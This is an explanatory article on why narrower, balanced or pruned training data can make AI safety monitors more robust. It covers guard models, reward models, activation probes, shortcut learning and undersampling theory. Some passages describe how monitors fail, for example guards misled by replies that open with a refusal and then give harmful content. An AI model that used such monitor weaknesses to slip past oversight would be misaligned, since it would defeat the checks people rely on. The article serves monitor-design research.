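# When narrower training data makes safety classifiers and monitors more robust

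## What safety classifiers and monitors are, and what "narrow" training data means

Safety classifiers and monitors are models that check the inputs, outputs or internal states of other AI systems. Some flag harmful requests and replies, some score the quality of an answer, and some look for warning signs in the numbers a language model computes. Nearly all of them learn from labeled examples, and developers then run them on text that differs from those examples. Broad training data can contain accidental cues to the right label, and some researchers have obtained more reliable monitors from smaller or more uniform sets. The usual advice is still to make the training data as broad as possible.

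The classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026), a system for making language models safer, shows how such a cue can arise. *SafeThinker* trained it on about 11,000 texts. The harmless ones came from two public collections: 3,000 from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions for tasks such as brainstorming and summarizing, and 3,000 from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations. All 4,950 harmful ones came from a third collection, which other researchers had built for a different purpose. A classifier can separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones by detecting requests for help with violence or crime, or by detecting whatever else sets the third collection apart, perhaps typical length, punctuation or opening words. Both rules would score well on new texts from the same three collections.

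*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes the same risk in a benchmark of 18 collections. A detector of malicious prompts might learn that anything formatted like WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to defeat safety training, is malicious, and that anything formatted like the Enron company emails is benign. Six of the collections contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for those eleven the collection alone determines the label. The collection is also easy to identify from the prompt. A classifier that Fomin trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time. A developer can check whether a detector depends on such information with a leave-one-source-out test, which involves training on all sources but one and testing on the one left out.

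### Guard models, reward models and activation probes

A guard model is a classifier that runs separately from the language model it protects. It labels a prompt, a reply or the pair as harmful or harmless according to a safety policy (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). Many guards return a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and several listed in *TRACE* (2026) also name the category of harm. Others return a probability. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) returns one after every token (a word or piece of a word) of a reply, so an application can cut the reply off partway. Guards' training data also varies considerably. Llama Guard learned from text that its developers collected and annotated, ShieldGemma from synthetic text, and WildGuard from a mixture of collected and synthetic text. The guard in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) pools more than 55 public datasets. The HaloGuard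 developers started from a "constitution", a written list of policies, and had language models generate harmful and harmless examples for each policy.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its score for the answer. Its training data consists of comparisons: for each prompt, people or automated judges look at two answers and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard way to turn these comparisons into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

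$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

and training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of 2 points means a probability of about 0.88, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. For this reason *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions against treating a score as the probability that an answer is correct. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several answers and to filter data. The first ones learned from preferences about a particular task, such as summarizing, while general-purpose ones are increasingly common, according to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026).

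An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token it processes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest kind. For a text of *n* tokens with activations **x**₁ to **x**ₙ, the probe computes

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j$$

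where **w** is a list of weights fixed in training. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. The language model has computed the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost. To train one, a developer feeds labeled texts through the language model and records the activations. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They used prompts that security experts had selected and labeled, synthetic conversations, and ordinary user traffic with personal details removed. Google has since put such probes into service in Gemini, its main language model.

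### Distribution shift and shortcuts

All three kinds of monitor face distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Cases from the second kind of data are called out-of-distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treat any body of data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, countries or groups of users. If domain *d* has distribution *P*<sub>d</sub> and supplies a share *q*<sub>d</sub> of the data, the whole is

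$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d$$

and a shift is a change in the shares. A domain may be missing from training altogether, as when a hospital installs a tumor detector that learned from other hospitals' slides. Or it may be present but rare in training and common in use.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces LR-Guard, a guard model with three versions, each trained on a different public collection of prompts. On the test prompts from one collection, ToxicChat, the version trained on ToxicChat reached an F1 score of 83.69, while the other two scored about 70. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) Because all three were tested on the same prompts, the gap cannot come from one test being harder than another, a confusion that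 Koh and colleagues warn against.

Only some of what a model learns still holds after a shift. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label, such as whether a reply could injure someone. A spurious correlation is a link between an irrelevant property and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. For instance, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) points out that in the training data of guard models, refusal phrases occur almost only in replies labeled "unharmful". But a reply can open with a refusal and then give the dangerous instructions anyway.

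Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation without a causal link. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. In practice, they object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not rely on it, or because it does social harm. The difference matters for monitors because a monitor can use a non-causal cue as long as the correlation lasts. In Bell and Wang's example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite well though neither causes the other.

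A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups under this name several failures that researchers already knew by other names: dataset bias, the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture), and "unintended cue learning" in animal psychology. In one of the paper's examples, rats that appeared to distinguish colors in a maze were smelling the paint.

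Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network on a toy set of images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images of the same kind but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. At least three rules fit the training images (shape, position and the number of white pixels), and testing on images of the same kind can't show which one the network uses. A medical example is closer to the problem of pooled collections. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

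### How a good average hides a failing group

Suppose a developer tests a harmful-text classifier on 1,000 texts, half of them harmful. Of the 500 harmless ones, 450 are ordinary and 50, such as a pharmacist's question about lethal doses, contain alarming words. The classifier has learned to react to alarming words.

| Group | Texts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 480 | 96% |
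| Harmless, ordinary | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 93.2% |

Average accuracy is 93.2%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, is 4%.

Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose every harmful text scores above every ordinary harmless one, but the alarming but harmless texts have the same spread of scores as the harmful ones, so a harmful text scores above an alarming one only half the time. Ordinary texts make up nine tenths of the harmless group, so AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which looks excellent.

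Now a medical forum adopts the classifier, and half of the harmless texts there contain alarming words. The unchanged classifier's AUROC drops to 0.75 and its average accuracy to 74%. Koh and colleagues measured a similar gap in a real classifier of toxic online comments, where mentions of certain identities can become a false sign of toxicity. It was right on 92.2% of comments overall and on 56.0% in the worst group. The groups depended on which of eight identities a comment mentioned, including Muslim, Black and female.

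### Four meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" is as loosely defined as its opposite, "diverse". Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. They found no agreement on what diversity meant, and some creators mistook size for diversity. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers still often leave the definition unclear.

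A monitor's training set can be narrow because it has few examples, draws on few sources (datasets, generators or institutions), covers few topics or formats, or contains little irrelevant variation. The strictest way to limit irrelevant variation is to use matched pairs, in which the two examples differ only in the property the monitor should detect. These restrictions often occur together, but they affect shortcuts differently.

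Removing training examples at random does not weaken a spurious correlation. If the SafeThinker developers had discarded every second text, all the harmful ones would still have come from a single collection, and the classifier would have had fewer examples from which to learn a better cue. Data pruning, the removal of chosen examples before training, can weaken the correlation because a developer can remove the examples in which cue and label agree.

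When a training set's harmful and harmless texts all come from one source, a model can't use the source to predict the label, but it may still be able to use other cues, even if the set is large and covers many topics. Lenin and colleagues generated 478,532 replies from one constitution that spans 490 categories, and used several language models so that the guard would not learn to rely on the style of any one of them. But almost 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so a guard could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply, and theirs largely did.

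The remedy was a smaller set of 106,043 replies, in which every safe reply is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. The same language model writes both replies in a pair, since otherwise the classifier could learn to recognize the writer's style instead of the harm. Such a set is narrow within each pair, but its prompts can cover any number of topics as long as each has a safe and an unsafe reply, because a cue that varies equally among safe and unsafe replies doesn't help predict the label.

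A developer can also remove a cue by holding it constant, for example by using only short texts. Length then can't help predict the label in training, but the model also isn't trained on long texts. Kramár and colleagues found that several kinds of probe trained on short prompts failed on very long ones.

The training data for those probes also shows that a dataset can be narrow in topic and still have the variety needed to discourage a shortcut. Almost all of it is about cyberattacks, but its harmless examples include both ordinary traffic and requests that closely resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. The rule that any mention of hacking is harmful gives the wrong answer on these requests, so training penalizes it. Harmless texts about cooking, travel and tax returns would cover many more topics, but they wouldn't penalize the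 rule because they don't mention hacking.

### The case for breadth and the case against it

The common advice is to broaden training data until it covers everything the monitor will be used on, partly because a model has little basis for judging a format or topic that is new to it. When Koh and colleagues trained models to find heads of wheat in photographs, accuracy on photographs from new countries was 49.6%. It rose to 63.3% when the training data included some photographs from those countries. The test photographs were the same in both cases, so the lower accuracy was not simply due to their difficulty.

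Training on many sources may also discourage shortcuts. A cue that predicts the label in one source will often fail in the next, so a model that has to fit many sources at once is more likely to use the core feature. Some support comes from robotics, where robots trained in simulation tend to rely on details of the simulator. Geirhos and colleagues report that varying color, texture and lighting helps a lot when these robots move to the real world. Kramár and colleagues similarly concluded from their own tests that probes needed both diverse training data and a better design to generalize broadly.

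The opposing claim is that uncontrolled breadth adds shortcuts. Each new source has its own layout, vocabulary and typical length, and when sources differ in their share of harmful texts, those incidental traits correlate with the label. Adding more data of the same kind does not remove the problem. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

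Developers can remove a stylistic cue from broad training data by adding harmless texts in the style of the harmful ones, so an advocate of breadth can blame the problem on careless pooling. But developers can only do this for cues they have noticed, and someone who merges 55 datasets is unlikely to notice them all. Whether the cues from so many sources cancel out or accumulate is an empirical question. Narrowing also requires foresight. A developer who writes matched pairs must decide in advance which properties to match, and one who restricts the data to a few formats risks leaving out some that the monitor will need.

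## Theory of why discarding training data can help on unfamiliar cases

A developer trains a classifier of harmful text on 1,000 texts from each of two sources. Source A has 900 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and source B has 100 harmful and 900 harmless ones. The classifier can use the style of the source, which it can always recognize. It can also use a core feature, such as a request for instructions that could injure someone. This feature gives the right label 85% of the time in both sources. A rule that uses only style, calling everything in A's style harmful and everything in B's style harmless, is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 texts, or 90%.

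### Which cue wins

The best way to combine the cues is to add up their log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a cue that is right with probability *p*. This assumes that the cues are independent given the label, so that among harmful texts, for example, the core feature misleads equally often in both styles. Then

$$\text{style: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20 \qquad\qquad \text{core feature: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73$$

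When the cues agree, the total is 3.93 and the classifier's answer has a 98% chance of being right. When they conflict, style outweighs the core feature by 0.46. They conflict on about 440 of the 2,000 texts, and style is right on 270 of those. So the best classifier for this training set follows style in every conflict and gives the same answers as if it ignored content. The pneumonia detector that relied on each hospital's pneumonia rate is a real example.

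Nothing has gone wrong by the standard of the training data, since 90% is better than 85%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, in which a spurious correlation can improve performance on data of the same kind. But accuracy falls to 50% on texts whose style has nothing to do with the label. Even in its own training set, the classifier gets all 100 harmless texts in A and all 100 harmful texts in B wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

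Undersampling means discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Here the developer would keep 100 texts for each combination of source and label, 400 in all. Style now predicts the correct label half the time, so its log-odds are ln 1 = 0 and the core feature determines every prediction. Accuracy is 85% both on the new texts and on a mixture like the original one, where it was 90% before undersampling.

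How much this matters depends on the strength of the cue. If the sources had split 800 to 200, the log-odds of style would have been ln 4 = 1.39. The core feature would then have outweighed style whenever the two conflicted, and undersampling would have changed none of the best classifier's answers. But weak cues can add up. Two independent cues that are each right 75% of the time have log-odds of 1.10 apiece, so when both point against the core feature, they outweigh it by 2.20 to 1.73. Cues from a broad pool can therefore do harm together even if each is harmless alone, though cues that point in opposite directions cancel.

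The developer could also balance the data by keeping all 2,000 texts and counting each of the 200 exceptional ones nine times. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for handling changes in where data comes from, describes both this method and discarding. The two have the same effect in the calculation above because it assumes the reliability of each cue is known. A real classifier has to learn the cues from examples, and the 400 left after discarding are worse for that than the full 2,000. Any advantage discarding has over the other method must therefore come from the way models learn.

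### Why reweighting can fail in large models

An overparameterized model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, including the exceptional ones. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when models grow well past the size needed to do this. In simulations and on two image datasets, they found that larger models could make more errors on minority groups even while their average error fell. The effect depended on the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups, and on how clearly the spurious feature stood out from the noise.

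The explanation comes from an analysis of a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of noise features unrelated to the label. The noise features make memorization possible. Each example has its own random pattern of noise, so the classifier can correct one wrong answer by adding weights that match that pattern, with almost no effect on its other answers. Many settings of the weights fit the whole training set, and training tends toward the one with the smallest weights overall. Every memorized example makes the weights larger, so training favors the solution that memorizes the fewest examples.

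In the two-source example, a classifier that relies on style has to memorize the 200 texts that go against their source, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorize the 300 texts on which that feature is misleading. Relying on style therefore takes less memorization. After undersampling, 400 texts remain. Style still fails on 200 of them, but the core feature fails on only 60, so relying on the core feature now takes less memorization. This count is rough because a real classifier can mix the two features. The formal proof requires a very small minority, a spurious feature with much less noise than the core feature, and enough noise features to memorize every training example.

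The same argument explains why giving the exceptional texts more weight may not help. A weight multiplies the penalty for an error, and a model that fits every example has no errors left to penalize. Even if each of the 200 exceptional texts is counted nine times, the comparison is still between memorizing those 200 texts and memorizing the 300 on which the core feature misleads. Undersampling changes the comparison because it removes 240 of those 300. Sagawa and colleagues found in experiments that, in large models, undersampling the majority gave low error on the minority, while giving the minority more weight did not.

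### How extreme examples move the boundary

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on memorization. They also study linear classifiers, and assume that a straight boundary can separate the training examples perfectly. The usual training procedure then converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Only the most extreme examples of each class affect where the boundary goes, and these tend to be more extreme in a larger class.

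With a single feature, the boundary is the midpoint between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class:

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_{\text{harmless}} x + \min_{\text{harmful}} x\right)$$

Suppose the feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, centered at −3.5 for harmless texts and 3.5 for harmful ones. A boundary at 0 would give both classes the same error rate. If the training set has 10,000 harmless texts and 100 harmful ones, the highest harmless text lies on average about 3.85 above its center, at 0.35, and the lowest harmful text about 2.51 below its center, at 0.99. The boundary will be near the midpoint of these extremes, ½(0.35 + 0.99) = 0.67. The classifier then misses about 0.23% of harmful texts, ten times as many as with a boundary at 0. Discarding 9,900 harmless texts leaves 100 in each class, so the extremes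 lie about equally far from their centers and the boundary returns to around 0.

This happens only if more data keeps extending the range. When a feature has a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, 100 examples already come close to the limit, and another 9,900 barely extend the range. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data in this case brings no reliable benefit and sometimes slightly raises the worst-class error.

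The model for spurious features has four clouds of points, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Two clouds are large and two are small. Within each label, the large cloud may extend farther from its center than the small one does, by more than the distance between the two centers. The small cloud then lies behind the large one as seen from the boundary, so the classifier learns the same boundary it would have learned without the minority examples. That boundary tilts toward the spurious feature. Undersampling makes the clouds extend equally far, so the minority examples affect the boundary again and the worst-group error falls.

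Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorems compare bell curves and other light-tailed distributions with bounded ones. They don't cover distributions that statisticians would call heavy-tailed, such as the Pareto distribution, although the abstract attributes the effect to "heavy tails". The assumption of perfect separation is also demanding, because for bell curves the classes must move farther apart as the dataset grows. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the features had tails, and balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 36% to 83%. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude only that their mechanism might contribute to such gains.

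### When the smaller group sets the limit

A better algorithm might still learn something from the examples that undersampling discards. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) worked out how much any algorithm could gain. They measure excess error, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, on test data in which the two groups are equally common. The minimax excess error is the lowest excess error that any algorithm can achieve on the data distribution where that algorithm does worst.

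Their first setting has one label that is much more common in training than the other. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the only assumption about the two classes is that their probability densities change gradually along this line. With *n*<sub>min</sub> examples of the rarer class,

$$\text{minimax excess error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{600\, n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

This limit does not depend on the number of majority examples. Even a developer with unlimited harmless texts would face it, because a classifier has to estimate which class is more likely at each point, and harmless texts provide no information about where the harmful ones lie.

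To construct a family of hard cases, Chatterji and colleagues divide the line into *K* intervals and, in each one, tilt the density of the minority class slightly to the left, slightly to the right, or not at all. Because densities can change only gradually, the tilt is at most about 1/*K* high, and a single example carries information of order 1/*K*³ about its direction. If *K* is about *n*<sub>min</sub><sup>1/3</sup>, all the minority examples together are not enough to determine the direction. Any algorithm then has to guess in many intervals, which lowers its accuracy by an amount of order 1/*K*.

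A simple undersampling method matches this rate. It discards majority examples until the classes are equal in size, divides the line into about *n*<sub>min</sub><sup>1/3</sup> intervals, and predicts the more common label in each. Its excess error is at most a constant divided by *n*<sub>min</sub><sup>1/3</sup>, so halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many minority examples. The method is minimax optimal up to a constant factor, which means no algorithm has a worst-case guarantee that improves faster. The lower bound is useful mainly for this rate, since its value is less than 0.02 percentage points with 1,000 minority examples.

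### The role of overlap

In the other setting, the groups differ in the inputs they contain, but the relation between input and label is the same in both. This fits a pool of sources if a text's content determines its label wherever the text comes from. Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap τ between the groups as 1 minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any one set of inputs. Identical groups have an overlap of 1, and groups with no inputs in common have an overlap of 0. The lower bound is now

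$$\frac{1}{200\,\big((2-\tau)\,n_{\min} + \tau\, n_{\text{maj}}\big)^{1/3}}$$

The expression in the large parentheses acts as an effective number of examples. With 1,800 majority and 200 minority examples, as in the two-source pool, it takes these values:

| Overlap | Effective examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 2,000 |

Undersampling leaves 400 examples regardless of the overlap. When the overlap is zero, no algorithm is guaranteed to benefit from the examples it discards. At full overlap, all 1,600 discarded examples are useful, and the lower bound for an algorithm that keeps them is about 40% lower. The shift between these two cases happens at an overlap of roughly *n*<sub>min</sub>/*n*<sub>maj</sub>, which is 0.11 here. If a monitor's majority group consists of chat messages and its minority group of shell commands, the overlap is close to zero, and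 adding chat messages will do little to improve its performance on commands. Two collections of chat messages on similar topics could overlap much more.

Chatterji and colleagues think that high overlap is unlikely in real datasets. A developer can check by training a classifier to tell the groups apart. If it is right 95% of the time on equal numbers of examples from each group, the overlap is at most 0.1. But total variation counts every difference, including ones that don't matter for the label. Two sources with different formatting may have almost no overlap by this measure, even though a model that ignores formatting could learn from both. The theorem covers the worst case, in which nothing links the labels in one region to those in another, so an algorithm that uses additional structure in the data can do better than undersampling.

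Discarding examples can be "optimal" even when keeping them would do no harm. Chatterji and colleagues started with photographs of 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, and trained neural networks with methods meant to correct the imbalance. Adding dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about 6 percentage points. Adding cats made little or no difference, and sometimes lowered accuracy. For a developer with few examples from one group, this is a stronger argument for collecting more of them than for deleting examples from the larger group.

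### Later theory on weighting, copying and pruning

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that the case for discarding weakens when a model can't fit every example. They study the retraining of a single linear layer on fixed features, which is close to what a developer does when training an activation probe. In their setting there are more examples than feature dimensions, and no straight boundary separates the classes. Weights then work, but the usual choice, the ratio of the class sizes, is too small. If π<sub>+</sub> and π<sub>−</sub> are the shares of the smaller and larger class and δ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, the best weight for the smaller class is

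$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

With a minority share of 20% and five examples per dimension, this gives a weight of 7 instead of 4. When each class center is two standard deviations from the midpoint, their formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with this weight and 9.1% with undersampling, which leaves only two examples per dimension. The two methods become equivalent when there are very many examples. If δ is greater than 2π<sub>+</sub>, no weight can make the two error rates equal.

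These formulas assume bell-curve features and a squared-error loss, and they cover rare classes but not spurious features. It can also be unclear which theory applies to a given probe. A probe with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 training texts has more dimensions than examples, which suggests that weights will fail. But Stromberg and colleagues found that two or three dimensions captured 99% of the variation in their image features, and this effective number of dimensions predicted the best weight better than the ratio of class sizes did.

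Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, analyze the opposite of undersampling, which is copying randomly chosen minority examples until the classes are equal in size. One part of their error guarantee for copying shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The other shrinks only as the number of minority examples grows, which agrees with the limit that Chatterji and colleagues found. Undersampling has a similar guarantee, but the first part is larger because it depends on the reduced dataset. They also examine SMOTE, a popular method that creates synthetic minority examples by perturbing real ones. Its guarantee has an extra term of the order of *n*<sub>min</sub><sup>−1/*d*</sup>, where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of minority examples and *d* is the number of features. This is about 0.5 for 1,000 minority examples and 10 features, so plain copying has the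 better guarantee.

Developers also discard individual examples for reasons unrelated to groups. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derive the exact test error of a linear classifier trained on data pruned this way. In their model, one rule labels the training data, another rule, the "oracle", decides which examples to keep, and the true rule labels the test data. An example is hard if it lies close to the oracle's boundary. They simulated four situations, with little or plenty of data and with accurate or inaccurate training labels, and compared keeping only hard examples with keeping a random subset. Keeping a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error when data was plentiful and the labels were accurate. In the other three situations, keeping all the data was best. They also prove that when data is abundant but the labels are inaccurate,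 a developer who must prune and has an excellent oracle should keep the easy examples instead.

### Unknown groups and missing sources

As Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can undersample by group only if they know the spurious attribute in advance and can tell which group each example belongs to. Developers often have a record of each example's source, but they may not have one for a cue such as a typical opening phrase. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) partly relaxes this requirement with a method that gives each training example its own weight and needs group labels only for a separate validation set. On standard benchmarks, the method matched or exceeded several others that had group labels for all the training data.

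Exact balance may not be necessary. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), the best models came from weights that left the groups unbalanced and varied within each group. Undersampling treats all examples in a group alike, so it is as likely to discard informative majority examples as redundant ones.

Balancing can fail even when the developer knows the groups. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, set out conditions under which balancing produces a robust model. They found that in many cases balancing the data is not equivalent to removing only the unwanted link from the task's causal structure, and that it can interfere with other remedies such as regularization (a penalty on model complexity). Even in the two-source example, a cue within each source, such as a difference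 in length, would remain after balancing.

The theorems about groups are also about balance, not low diversity. The 400 texts left after undersampling still come from both sources. If the developer had kept only source A, with its 900 harmful and 100 harmless texts, style would be constant and so useless as a cue, but 90% of the texts would be harmful. Every text would then start with log-odds of 2.20 toward "harmful", which the core feature's 1.73 can't overturn, so the best classifier for this set would call everything harmful. Keeping 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts from A would remove the imbalance and make the core feature decisive. But the classifier would have no examples in B's style, and whether it could recognize the core feature there would depend on how much A's texts have in common with B's.

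## Experiments that prune individual training examples

Developers can also prune training data one example at a time, instead of by group or source. They score each example, remove those above or below a cutoff, and train a new model on the rest. Most experiments of this kind use photographs, and a few use text. Their results seem to conflict on whether removing or keeping the hardest examples makes a model more robust.

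### How researchers score difficulty

The most common score is EL2N, the size of a model's error on an example early in training. A developer trains a network for a few epochs (passes through the data) and records the probability it gives to each possible label. If **p**(*x*) lists these probabilities for example *x*, and **y** has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other, then

$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \lVert \mathbf{p}(x) - \mathbf{y} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2}$$

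With two labels, this score is √2 times the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. A harmful text scores 0.14 if the network assigns "harmful" a probability of 0.9, and 1.13 if it assigns 0.2.

Other scores also come from a model's training on the task. The forgetting score counts how often the network gets an example right and later gets it wrong, and the uncertainty score measures how evenly its probabilities are spread. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares these with embedding-based scores. A network trained earlier on other data converts each example into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the score is the distance from the embedding to a reference point, such as the center of the example's class or the nearest of several cluster centers. Unlike EL2N, which is high when a model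 gets the label wrong, an embedding-based score is high when the example is unusual, even if its label is easy to predict.

Researchers first used such scores to save computation. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analyzed a simple linear classifier and found that keeping the hard examples worked best when data was plentiful, and keeping the easy ones worked best when it was scarce. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, followed the same pattern. But they measured average error on the same kind of data as the training set, and that error can fall even when a model relies on a shortcut.

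A high EL2N score also doesn't reveal why an example is hard. In the pool of two sources described earlier, a text's style indicates the correct label 90% of the time and the core feature does so 85% of the time. If the scoring network has learned both reliabilities correctly, the 2,000 texts fall into four kinds:

| Style | Core feature | Texts | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,530 | 0.03 |
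| Right | Misleading | 270 | 0.55 |
| Misleading | Right | 170 | 0.87 |
| Misleading | Misleading | 30 | 1.39 |

If the developer removes the hardest 200 texts, all the exceptions to the style rule disappear, so style predicts the label perfectly. Keeping only the hardest 400 is no better, because it removes all 1,530 texts on which both cues are right. The best classifier for the remaining texts gives the opposite answer whenever the cues agree, and it would be right on 15% of the original pool.

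It is better to remove the 270 texts where style predicts the label correctly but the core feature is misleading. The core feature is then right in every remaining text where the two disagree. A classifier trained on these texts is 85% accurate whether or not style still predicts the label. The 270 removed texts are the hardest of those that fit the style rule, so a developer who knows each text's source can find them. Undersampling would discard 1,600 texts to get the same result.

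### A cue planted in 100 examples

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested whether hard examples of this kind are the ones that teach a network a shortcut. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and computed each image's EL2N score after the tenth epoch. The original photographs contain few strong spurious cues, so the score mainly reflects how hard the object is to recognize. They then drew a line through the middle of 100 images from one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. To test it, they drew the same line on images of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

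When the line was planted in the 100 hardest training images in a class, the network misclassified nearly all the test images. When it was planted in the 100 easiest, the network misclassified almost none, even with a wider line. The network relied on the line early in training in both cases, but later stopped doing so with easy images. This is probably because it can learn to classify easy images from the object alone, so the line does little to reduce its remaining error, while on hard images the line continues to help. Mulchandani and Kim also planted the line in sets of 100 images of intermediate difficulty, and misclassifications rose increasingly fast as the images got harder.

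Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed every pair containing a negation word, then added the word "never" to the end of 100 of the 191,504 training pairs, all contradictory. For the test, they added "never" to pairs from the other two classes. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% for a model trained without the planted word, 55.2% when the word was in the easiest pairs and 1.0% when it was in the hardest. Planting the word in the easiest pairs thus lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, although Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples do not contribute to spurious correlations.

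A network can learn a spurious correlation from even fewer examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to randomly chosen images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They then counted how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the network's predicted probability for that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong noise spread over the whole image, one to three training examples had a clear effect. Small patterns in one corner usually needed more.

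Yang and colleagues also tested natural cues, such as an autumn setting that appeared with only one kind of object in training. Ten such photographs, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly changed the predictions in five of nine trials. In the experiments with planted patterns, average accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed.

### Removing the hardest examples

If a classifier relies on a shortcut because of a few hard training examples, removing those examples should reduce that reliance. Mulchandani and Kim tested this with a classifier that labels celebrity photographs from CelebA as male or female. In their training set, some of the men wore eyeglasses and none of the women did, so the important test was accuracy on women with eyeglasses.

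They first removed only photographs of men with eyeglasses, starting with either the hardest or the easiest. Removing the hardest 10%, which they put at 1% of the whole training set, substantially raised accuracy on women with eyeglasses. Removing even the easiest 97% gave no improvement, so the hardest 3% were enough to sustain the shortcut. Removing the hard ones did not lower overall accuracy much.

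Mulchandani and Kim then repeated the test without using information about who wore eyeglasses, removing the hardest photographs from each class as a whole. Accuracy on women with eyeglasses rose again. The same method reduced errors on Hard ImageNet, where a model can mistake dog sleds for skis because both appear with snow, trees and people.

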